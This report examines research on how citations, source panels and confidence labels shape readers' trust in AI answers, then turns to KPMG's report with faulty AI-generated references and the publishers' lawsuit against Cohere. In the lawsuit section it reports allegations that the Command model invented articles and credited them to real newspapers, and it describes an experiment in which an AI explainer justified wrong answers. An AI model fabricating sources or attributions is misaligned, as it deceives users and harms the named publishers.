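Suppose a reader assumes that links support 90% of the sentences they are attached to. If the real figure is 67%, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the reader's error is

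90 − 67 = 23 percentage points of overtrust.

The reader expects 10 of 100 such sentences to lack support, but 33 do. Another reader, who assumes that 50% are supported, trusts them 17 points too little. If Google improved its links until they supported 89% of sentences, the first reader would be off by only 1 point without having changed their mind, while the second would be off by 39.

Neither trust experiment can show whether participants trusted the answers too much, because a trust rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't mean that someone expects 80% of the citations to be good. The experiments do show what raised or lowered trust, which can be compared with what should raise or lower it.

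In the September 2026 audit of health questions, AI Overviews with citations scored no higher for accuracy and completeness than those without. If that holds more widely, a reader who never clicks the links has no reason to trust an answer even slightly more for having them. The presence of links doesn't suggest that an answer is more accurate, though it does give the reader a way to check.

### Trusting an answer and acting on it

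These experiments measured trust by what people said about an answer. Reliance is how people act on an answer, such as by copying a figure or following medical advice, and either can change without the other. Suppose two readers each see 100 cited sentences, 33 of which lack support from their sources. Both will copy a sentence into a report without checking it if they are at least 80% sure that the source supports it. The reader who assumes that 90% of the sentences are supported copies all 100, while the one who assumes 67% checks them first. If both needed to be only 60% sure, they would both copy all 100 without checking, despite their different levels of trust.

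Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both in an experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system, sometimes with three links, and then gave their own. All the links led to real, relevant pages. The table shows the results when the AI's answers had no explanation.

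| Result | No links | Three links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants agreed with a correct answer | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Participants agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Rating of a wrong answer's justification (1–7) | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in their own answer after seeing a wrong one (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

Participants rated wrong answers as better justified when they had links, but agreed with them less often. Researchers who collected only ratings would have concluded that links made wrong answers more persuasive. Agreement with wrong answers was high with or without links, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so the wrong answer often matched what participants already thought.

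Good links can reduce reliance on a wrong answer because the linked page may contradict it. Participants clicked at least one link in about 28% of the tasks that included links. Even with good links, more than two-thirds of participants still went along with the wrong answer. These results may not apply to wrong citations, since a broken or irrelevant link doesn't show readers that the answer is wrong.

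In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The two effects canceled out, so trust made no difference to their overall accuracy. A design that raises or lowers trust in every answer equally may therefore do little to improve accuracy if the chatbot is right only half the time.

Sohn, Hong and Park measured how much people relied on answers with mismatched citations. They presented their pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, at a workshop in Seoul in November 2025. Six people answered quiz questions with the help of a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Each answer linked to either a supporting page or an unrelated one, which participants could view by pressing a button. Half the answers also began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

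Participants viewed the source for 70% of the answers that expressed uncertainty and 30% of those that didn't. After viewing it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. This suggests that readers react to a bad citation once they see the source.

Sohn and colleagues also report that stating uncertainty reduced reliance more when the citation was unrelated. Acceptance fell by 10 percentage points for those answers and by about 7 points for the others. With 60 answers in each condition, those drops are six answers and four, a difference far too small to support the claim.

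The published figures also seem inconsistent. They imply that when participants had not viewed the source, they accepted about 99% of answers with unrelated sources but only 62% of answers with matching ones, even though they should have had no way to tell the two apart. The study reports only how often people accepted answers, not how often they were right to. Someone who rejects a correct answer because its link is unrelated has noticed a real fault in the citation but still ends up without the answer.

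### Sound answers without a source

Readers can also trust a correct answer too little because it shows no source. There is much less evidence on this, since most research is about people believing too much.

Li and Aral showed both groups the same text, but only one group saw it with links. The group without links trusted it 0.09 points less, although it was equally accurate. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the nine searches, including the one that returned the faulty answer about inflation, which deserved less trust. The comparison also can't establish whether the group without links trusted the sound answers too little or the group with links trusted them too much.

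Kim and colleagues tested this more directly, because they knew which answers were correct. Without links, 67.2% of participants agreed with a correct answer, compared with 73.4% with links. That would mean about six people in 100 rejected a correct answer because it had no source, but the team did not report this difference as statistically significant. When the answer came with a short explanation, as most chatbot answers do, the gap shrank to less than two points (78.2% without links and 79.9% with them).

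Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, examined what happens when a system states that it has no source. They showed crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which one they trusted more. In the part of the study about sources, one answer drew on relevant documents and the other came from the model's memory. The workers then saw the same pair again, with a list of supporting passages for the document-based answer and a notice that the other had "no traceable origin". In 23 of 100 comparisons, they switched from preferring the answer without a source to preferring the one with sources.

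Such a notice resembles the label that Wallat and colleagues proposed for answers from memory, so it matters whether it would put readers off good answers. This study can't show whether it would, because Łajewska and Balog deliberately made the answers from memory weaker, and the workers were usually right to switch. Only 21 people took part, and six of them did 60% of the work. Some workers said they didn't need sources for subjective questions, so any loss of trust might be limited to factual ones.

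## Source displays: whether readers check, and what helps them judge

Participants in the trust experiments seldom looked at the linked pages. A source display can help people tell right claims from wrong ones only if they look at the evidence, so the design of the display matters.

### How often readers open a source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) put 30 questions to nine AI systems in July 2025 and collected 1,517 references for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. All nine placed references within the text. Six also used a sidebar, and five also used a list at the bottom. Seven responded when the user hovered over a reference, typically by showing a preview.

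The researchers graded each reference's accuracy from 1 to 4 and gave the lowest grade to pages that didn't exist or wouldn't open. ChatGPT averaged 3.25, and Alibaba's Qwen came last with 2.27. These grades describe the sources, so a page with a high grade could still fail to support the sentence that cites it.

Twelve undergraduates then used all nine systems and judged the accuracy of the answers. Rates of hovering and clicking stayed below 25% on every system and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. These low rates are notable because the students' task gave them a reason to check. But 12 students are too few to rank nine systems, and mouse movements don't show whether someone read a source's name on the screen. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, which Ouyang and Narechania see as a possible "trust gap", though the satisfaction may have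 been deserved if the answers were right.

Browsing records from a larger group, 900 US adults in March 2025, show even less clicking. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the team counted only the first three links and collected the Overviews in April, by which time some may have changed.

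People describe themselves as more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users in which about 95% said they check answers some of the time and only 39 people said they never do. Both findings can be true, since someone who checks one answer in a hundred does check sometimes. People may also check by running a new search instead of opening the link.

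Some people check sources far more than others. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four tasks that offered sources.

### Passages, whole articles and AI explanations

If most people won't open a page, a system can show them part of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways to help people check an AI's work. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had taken from articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong.

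One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
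| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow approximately from the two above them. If *A* is the share of answers accepted, *R* the share of judgments that were right and *w* the share of wrong answers accepted, then with 30% of answers wrong,

w = (A − R + 0.3) / 0.6

The groups judged about the same share of answers correctly, but their errors differed greatly. People who saw the AI explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, more than twice the share in either of the other groups. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so the explanation increased trust whether or not the answer was right.

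Compared with the full article, the paragraphs lowered acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by about seven points. Readers therefore told correct answers from wrong ones about equally well with either display, but they judged each answer 13 seconds faster with the paragraphs. On answers that summarized or listed several points, readers were less accurate with the paragraphs than with the full article, though the difference could be chance. The paragraphs may have left out something important for those answers.

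The comparison put AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they prompted that AI to justify the answer even when the answer was wrong, and it only sometimes objected instead. An AI asked to look for errors might have helped more.

### Supplied searches and searches people run themselves

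Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether it matters who does the searching. Each of their 560 participants rated the accuracy of nine AI answers: three genuine, three with minor errors and three with major errors. One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The genuine answer was that it generally passes through the body undigested. The version with a minor error added that gum often blocks the intestines, and the version with a major error claimed that gum wraps around the organs and causes laughter.

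One group of participants saw only the answers, and a second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results. A third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of what they found.

| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | Genuine | Minor errors | Major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

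Both kinds of search lowered ratings of wrong answers by similar amounts, but only people's own searches also raised ratings of genuine ones. A good display should do both. The quality of the results probably doesn't explain the difference, since about 91% of searches in both groups turned up a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer.

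The experiment required people to search, so it can't show how many would search by choice. Answers with minor errors still averaged about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, even when the evidence was on the screen.

### Opening the analysis behind a number

Some claims come from calculations that a link to a web page can't show. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built citations that show the steps of an analysis. For example, a chatbot might report that 31.3% of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their carts. Holding the mouse over the figure opens a panel showing that 67.3% of those visitors added an item and 36% reached the checkout. The difference is 31.3 points, so the figure is a share of all those visitors, not only of those who added an item.

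The team tested the citations in two experiments with 90 people each. In the first, where every claim was correct, citations raised the average accuracy rating from 0.93 to 2.55 on a scale from −3 to +3. Showing the computer code instead raised it to 2.44. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong.

| Average accuracy rating (−3 to +3) | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
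| No explanation | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Computer code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Citation with analysis | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the wrong claims slightly higher than the correct ones, but with citations they rated the correct claims almost five points higher than the wrong ones.

Readers would gain less from ordinary citations than that gap suggests. The panel was already open, so participants didn't have to decide to look. The display also used red to mark each wrong claim and the step where it went wrong. The researchers knew which claims were wrong and the marks were always right, so a participant could have rated the claims by color alone.

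The results for code are better evidence that seeing the analysis helps, because the code had no red marks. Seeing the code still raised ratings of correct claims by 1.3 points and lowered ratings of wrong ones by 1.6, although about half of the people who saw it had little or no coding experience. The code was also already on the screen, next to the claims.

A display that exposes errors can make the system look worse. In the second experiment, people who saw citations rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 0.77, while those who saw code rated it at 1.80. Both kinds of search in Nahar and colleagues' experiment also lowered people's opinion of the AI. A company that gives its users better evidence might therefore lose goodwill.

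Lower trust in a system doesn't always change what people do with its answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in answers about research to evidence from papers. In a test with 26 people, the interface lowered trust in language models but did not significantly change how much people relied on the answers.

### Evidence for and against a claim

The displays described so far mostly help a reader decide whether one claim is right. Research questions often have mixed evidence, and Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, designed citations for that situation. They first posted the work in October 2025. A reader who clicks on a cited sentence can go through it in stages:

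1. The sentence splits into separate claims.
2. Colored bars show how many excerpts support or contradict a claim, and whether each source gives its own evidence or cites another study.
3. The reader opens an excerpt, then the paper it came from, with a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.
4. If the excerpt cites another study, the reader can open excerpts from that study too.

The display draws evidence from every source the answer cites, not just those attached to the sentence. In the earlier drug-safety example, a reader could see the four pages with the new warning only if the answer had cited them elsewhere. Otherwise, the bars would show only support. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the choice of sources also biases the display.

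They tested it with 15 graduate and medical students. Each student spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with the new display and ten minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that answered questions about the same papers. The students then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool the students had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new display and 2.87 with the chatbot. Students also remembered more of the evidence with the new display, but the team had drawn the memory questions from that display, which gave it an advantage.

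This is encouraging evidence that the display helps experienced readers describe mixed evidence. The study did not measure whether the display raised trust in correct claims and lowered it in wrong ones. The prototype is too slow for existing search services, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand.

### Why a bare link and an open passage differ

In the trust experiments, links raised trust a little just by being there. A numbered link looks the same beside a correct claim as beside a wrong one, so a reader who doesn't open it can only react to its presence. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said of links that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

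Confidence labels have the same weakness. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it had source icons, a confidence label or neither. People rated answers labelled high confidence 0.15 points more accurate on a five-point scale than those labelled low confidence, which was about the same as the difference between right and wrong answers. The label had a similar effect whether the answer was right or wrong. Source icons made no clear difference to accuracy ratings, but people couldn't open them in a screenshot.

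Evidence that people can read affects them differently because its content depends on the claim. A simple model shows how both findings can be true. Let *c* be the share of readers who inspect the evidence, *b* the trust that others gain from seeing a link, and *d* the trust that inspectors lose when the evidence contradicts the claim. The average change in trust in a wrong claim is then

(1 − c) × b − c × d

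Suppose a link raises trust in a wrong claim by *b* = 0.1 points among readers who don't inspect the evidence and lowers it by *d* = 1 point among those who do. The value of *b* is close to the effect of links in the larger trust experiment, but *d* is made up. If 1% of readers inspect the evidence, as with AI Overviews, average trust in the claim rises by 0.09 points. If 28% do, roughly the share of tasks in which Kim and colleagues' participants clicked, it falls by 0.21 points. The two effects cancel out at about 9%. Whether the same link misleads or helps readers on average can therefore depend on how many of them inspect the evidence.

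Opening the evidence by default, as Law and colleagues did, makes *c* much larger. This helps only if the evidence shown reveals the error, and a well-chosen excerpt could hide it.

### One sentence with three labels

A display can also avoid misleading readers by being specific about what information the system has. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. A label that describes a particular event or passage leaves less room for differing interpretations.

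The table shows three such labels applied to the sentence "Swallowed gum usually passes through the body undigested." Both the labels' wording and the hospital page are made up.

| Label | What the reader sees | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved | "Page retrieved for this answer: a hospital's advice on swallowed objects" | Whether the page supports the sentence, and whether the model used it |
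| Supported | "Supporting passage: 'The body can't digest gum, but it normally passes through.'" | Whether the model used the passage, and whether other pages disagree |
| Training knowledge | "Written from training, with no pages retrieved" | Whose writing the model learned from, and whether the sentence is true |

A company can use its search log to assign the first label. That label should apply to the whole answer, because readers would probably assume that a retrieved page shown beside a sentence supports that sentence. None of the labels indicates that the model used a page.

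The second label requires a person or an automated checker to compare the passage with the sentence, and automated checkers make mistakes. At the error rates found in the September 2026 health audit, about 8% of the public HallOumi model's "supported" labels would be wrong, and about a quarter of the statements without the label would in fact be supported. Readers can catch some of these mistakes if they see the passage, but with only a green tick they have to trust a second AI.

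The third label is safe only when the system had no documents to work from. If the system retrieved pages and the checker found no support for a sentence in them, the sentence may have come from training, or the checker may have missed the right passage. "No supporting passage found" would be more accurate in that case.

### The cost in time and attention

Reading evidence takes time even when a display makes it easy to find. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking ten claims would take about five and a half minutes with passages and more than seven and a half with full articles. AI explanations would cut the time to about four minutes, but the reader would miss more errors.

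In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. They answered correctly 60% of the time when they clicked and 49% when they didn't, although the people who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. When the AI was wrong, those who clicked got only 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't.

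The layout of sources affects how people use them. For *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) had 372 people write short essays with an AI's help and cite at least four sources. Each person saw the sources in one of four layouts. On average, people who had a sidebar beside the text moved the mouse over its source cards 33 times but clicked on them fewer than two times. People spent 69 seconds reading sources when they had to open a collapsed list, compared with 23 seconds when details popped up under the mouse. The layouts had no detectable effect on trust.

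The sidebar helped people combine sources in their essays, as graded by an AI, but only when there were many citations. He and Liu's estimates imply that it worked better than the collapsed list above about 22 citations per session, and the average session had about 26. With fewer citations, it seems to have distracted people.

Showing a passage for every sentence would waste much of a reader's attention. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of people considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. A system could show the passage by default beside a drug dose or a legal deadline, and keep it behind a click for lower-stakes advice, such as advice about gum.

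## A consultancy report and a publishers' lawsuit: who answers for a false citation

Trusting an unchecked AI answer about swallowed gum carries little risk. False citations in a firm's own report, or invented articles that a chatbot attributes to a newspaper, have larger consequences. In June 2026 the Big Four consulting firm KPMG took down a report on AI after outsiders found that most of its references were faulty. In New York, 14 publishers are suing the AI company Cohere, partly over invented articles attributed to them.

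### KPMG's 45 references

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. One section used case studies from different countries, supported by 45 references, to show how organizations were using AI agents.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked all 45 references. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* counts only five as accurate. Another 28 had a reworded title, and often a wrong author or date, but GPTZero could still identify a likely source. The remaining 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the case studies.

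| Reference | Source supports the case study | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered but identifiable (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Some of KPMG's altered references could be formatting issues, as GPTZero expects the firm's defenders to argue, because 11 of the 28 led to a source that fully supported the case study. But formatting can't explain the other problems. KPMG wrote that the Japanese railway company JR East used AI agents to predict disruptions, and cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. It also credited the Austrian electricity company Verbund with technology that a Swedish start-up was developing, when Verbund's venture capital unit had only invested in the start-up.

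Checking that a source exists would not have been enough either. One of the five accurate references was to a FinTech Magazine article about the Swiss bank UBS and a Microsoft AI platform. KPMG cited it to support a claim that UBS used AI agents in investment advice and compliance, but GPTZero found no description of such agents in the article. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero's reference checker searches the web and academic databases to confirm that a cited paper exists, so it could pass a reference like this one. GPTZero relied on a human expert to judge whether a source supported the claim.

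GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, and it ends its article by inviting readers to try its checker. It acknowledges that the checker flags any reference it can't verify online, which produces false alarms. Some of the expert's grades also seem harsh. The expert counted one source as only partial support because a human researcher was unlikely to have chosen such a poor one, and failed another because its footnote seemed to be two paragraphs late.

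The main finding doesn't depend on GPTZero, however, because the Financial Times verified the errors and contacted organizations named in the report. Its story, which Swissinfo republished as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, quotes UBS as calling KPMG's claims "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways called the claim about its service "not accurate", and Transport for London called another claim "misleading". The evidence that AI caused the errors is more indirect, consisting mainly of the type of mistake and the results of GPTZero's own AI detector.

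KPMG International removed the report from its websites and began an investigation. Its spokesman said that staff must follow its rules on AI, including "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". In the quoted statement, he didn't say whether anyone had checked the references or, if so, who.

By then, several trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had covered the report, and GPTZero found ChatGPT and Gemini citing it. GPTZero identifies only one repeated claim, that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. KPMG had credited this to "KPMG research", but its survey of chief executives from the same month put the figure for a similar statement at 71%. GPTZero says there may be an innocent explanation. The coverage shows that people relied on KPMG's name, but there is little evidence that anyone acted on the false case studies.

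EY, another Big Four firm, withdrew a study in May 2026 after GPTZero found fake footnotes in it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted in April that a filing in a bankruptcy case contained AI-generated errors, including misreadings of the bankruptcy code. GPTZero also found invented references in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Fortune reported.

### How a citation moves the blame

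KPMG's report said that NHS Greater Manchester, part of Britain's health service, used AI agents to predict hospital readmissions, triage patients and automate referrals. The reference for this claim named NHS Greater Manchester as the author and appears to point to a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer. A spokesperson said that KPMG's claim "doesn't really align" with the release.

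A reader who learned that the claim was false but hadn't opened the release could reasonably conclude that the NHS had exaggerated its own use of AI, so the NHS has to deny something it never said. The citation also makes KPMG appear to have trusted a bad source, when the source was sound and the error was in KPMG's report.

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that people may be less likely to challenge AI errors because such errors often have no identifiable author. A false citation creates a different problem because it attributes the error to an author who had nothing to do with it.

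### Invented articles under newspapers' names

Advance Local Media, Forbes, the Guardian and 11 other publishers sued Cohere in February 2025. Cohere makes the Command models, one of which Wallat and colleagues used in the first planting experiment. The publishers allege that when Command searches the web, it reproduces or closely paraphrases their articles. They also allege that when search is off and a user asks for a particular article, Command often makes one up and presents it as theirs.

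According to the publishers' brief, *Memo of Law in Opp. to Motion to Dismiss* (News Media Alliance, 2025), Command was asked for a story from a Texas newspaper and replied, "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram", followed by an article containing invented details. Engadget's *Major publishers sue AI startup Cohere over copyright infringement* describes another case from the suit, in which Command confused the Hamas attack on the Nova music festival in Israel with a 2020 shooting in Nova Scotia.

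In court documents, the publishers make this allegation and give examples, but no court has yet found it to be true. The publishers quote Cohere's motion as calling the false credit "nothing more than an error".

The publishers needed trademark law as well as copyright because copyright protects an author's wording, and an invented article may copy nothing but the newspaper's name. The Lanham Act, a US trademark statute, forbids using another company's name in a way that is likely to confuse customers about who made a product.

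Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims and parts of the copyright claims. Judge Colleen McMahon refused on November 13, 2025. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, considered three main defenses to the trademark claims:

- **Cohere did not use the names in commerce.** Cohere argued that customers pay for access to its models, not for particular answers, and that each answer goes to only one user. McMahon replied that the names appeared in a free trial meant to attract paying customers, and that the invented articles could draw readers away from the publishers.
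- **Nobody was confused.** Cohere said the publishers had not identified one confused customer. McMahon thought confusion plausible because the names were identical to the publishers' own, and because publishers have announced licensing deals with other AI companies.
- **The names only identified what the user had asked for.** The law allows a company to name another's product in order to refer to it. McMahon doubted that this covers an article the newspaper never wrote, and agreed with the publishers that the same logic would let anyone label a handbag "Chanel". She left the final decision on this defense for later.

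The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Cited and Indicted* (2025), considers the trademark part the most novel aspect of the ruling, whereas McMahon called it "a classic passing-off claim". Both descriptions are fair, because selling one's own goods under someone else's name is an old wrong, but here the seller may not have intended it.

At this stage, McMahon had to assume that the facts the publishers alleged were true, so the ruling means only that the claims can proceed. Cohere's strongest argument may be that the examples came from the publishers' investigators, not ordinary customers. McMahon accepted such examples for now and left how extensively Cohere used the names to be decided on the evidence. The News Media Alliance's *Complaint* (2025) points out that Cohere's first marketing example for its chat assistant, in July 2023, drew on a Wired article. That is evidence that Cohere promoted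 the assistant for reading news, but not that customers often asked for articles with search turned off.

Cohere has since filed its answer to the complaint. Motions for summary judgment, which ask the judge to decide claims without a trial, are due on December 18, 2026, according to *Judge McMahon issues revised scheduling order in Advanced Local Media v. Cohere* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

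Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster have brought similar claims against Perplexity and OpenAI. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II* explains that in the OpenAI suit the two publishers also object to undisclosed omissions in text shown with their names. On that theory, a publisher could complain even if every sentence credited to it were accurate.

### Missing credit is harder to challenge

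Trademark law offers less help to a source that gets no credit than to one credited with articles it didn't write. Cohere relied on *Dastar*, a 2003 Supreme Court case about a company that distributed another's work without attribution. McMahon held that *Dastar* does not protect a company that puts someone else's name on its own articles. But she also read it as barring a trademark claim based only on taking a work's content.

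Suppose a local newspaper is the only outlet to discover that a mayor has sold public land to a relative. A chatbot retrieves the story and reports the facts in new words, without naming the newspaper. The newspaper has no trademark claim like the one against Cohere, because the chatbot didn't use its name falsely. Copyright is unlikely to help either, because it doesn't protect facts. McMahon wrote that there was "no question" that Cohere could republish the facts in the publishers' articles.

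A newspaper may not find out that an AI system used its story without credit. A false credit names the newspaper, so a reader can notice it and complain, but an answer with no credit looks the same as one based on another source, and usually only the user sees it. A search log could at least prove that the system had retrieved the story.

Cohere's product had a panel close to such a log, called "Under the Hood", which showed users the full documents behind an answer. The panel helped users check answers, but the publishers used it as evidence of copying, which gives other companies a reason to show less of their source material.

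### What each party can do

Responsibility is easier to divide if we look at what each party could have done about the error. The table shows what each could do in practice, not their legal duties.

| Party | What it can do | What it can't easily do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Make the system decline to supply an article it doesn't have, and show what it retrieved | Check every answer |
| Firm that publishes | Open every source before publication | Find out which sources the model used |
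| Person who signs | Ask who checked the sources, and test a few | Redo all the work of colleagues |
| Reader | Open the sources for claims that matter | Check a source that is invented or missing |

In the Cohere case, most of the responsibility belongs with the developer, because nobody else controls what Command does when it lacks an article. The publishers suggest that it could simply tell the user that Cohere doesn't have access to the article. That reply would still name the Star-Telegram, but only to identify what the user wanted.

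The case for holding the firm responsible is stronger for KPMG, which chose the claims, put its name on them and had time to check. Checking 45 references would take 7.5 hours at the ten minutes per sentence that Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed. If 100 readers each did the same check, they would spend 750 hours in total, far more than if the firm checked once. KPMG's references might have taken longer because so many were vague, but a firm should know where its own evidence came from.

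The people who sign a report may be less involved than they appear. KPMG's national editions were mostly the same except for the foreword's author and the contact details. Someone who signed a foreword may never have seen the references, and it would be unfair to blame them for each mistake. But their name gives local readers a reason to trust the report, so they should at least confirm that someone has checked it.

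Journalists who covered the report were publishing its claims as well as reading them, so they had more reason to check them than someone reading for general interest.

### Does a warning to check the sources settle it?

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes and that users should verify its answers. The best argument that this notice is enough is that developers can't check every answer, while users know which claims matter to them. Someone preparing a client report has more reason to check than someone settling a bet. If developers were liable for every faulty link, they might remove links, which would make answers harder to verify.

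This argument works well for professional users. If KPMG's staff used an AI tool that carried such a warning, they had the skills and resources to follow it, and KPMG's rules required them to. The developer could fairly say that KPMG chose to publish unchecked references. KPMG couldn't as easily give its readers the same warning, because people consult a firm like KPMG partly to avoid doing the research themselves.

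A warning is most useful when the source is real but does not support the text. Anyone who opened JR East's press release could see that it wasn't about AI. The Verbund error would take more careful reading to spot, because the press release cited there does mention Verbund, energy and AI. Few readers open sources, and Shao notes that the effect of small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. A warning may therefore protect the company more than it helps the reader.

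If the source is invented, a reader who follows the advice may find nothing, but can't be sure that the source doesn't exist. The article might be behind a paywall, have moved or have a different title. Even GPTZero's investigators couldn't resolve 12 of KPMG's references. The advice is even less useful to someone who has asked Command for a newspaper article, because the invented text appears to be the source. To check it, they would need the real article, which is what they asked for.

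If the source is not shown, readers can't check it. The reader of the story about the mayor can look for other coverage, but won't learn from the warning that a local newspaper did the reporting.

A warning also does little for the organization whose name or work the system has misused. The Star-Telegram never agreed to rely on Cohere's users to tell real articles from invented ones. A prominent notice might make confusion less likely, which could matter in a trademark case, but McMahon did not discuss disclaimers in the ruling. In the German case over AI Overviews, Google was held liable despite its warning.
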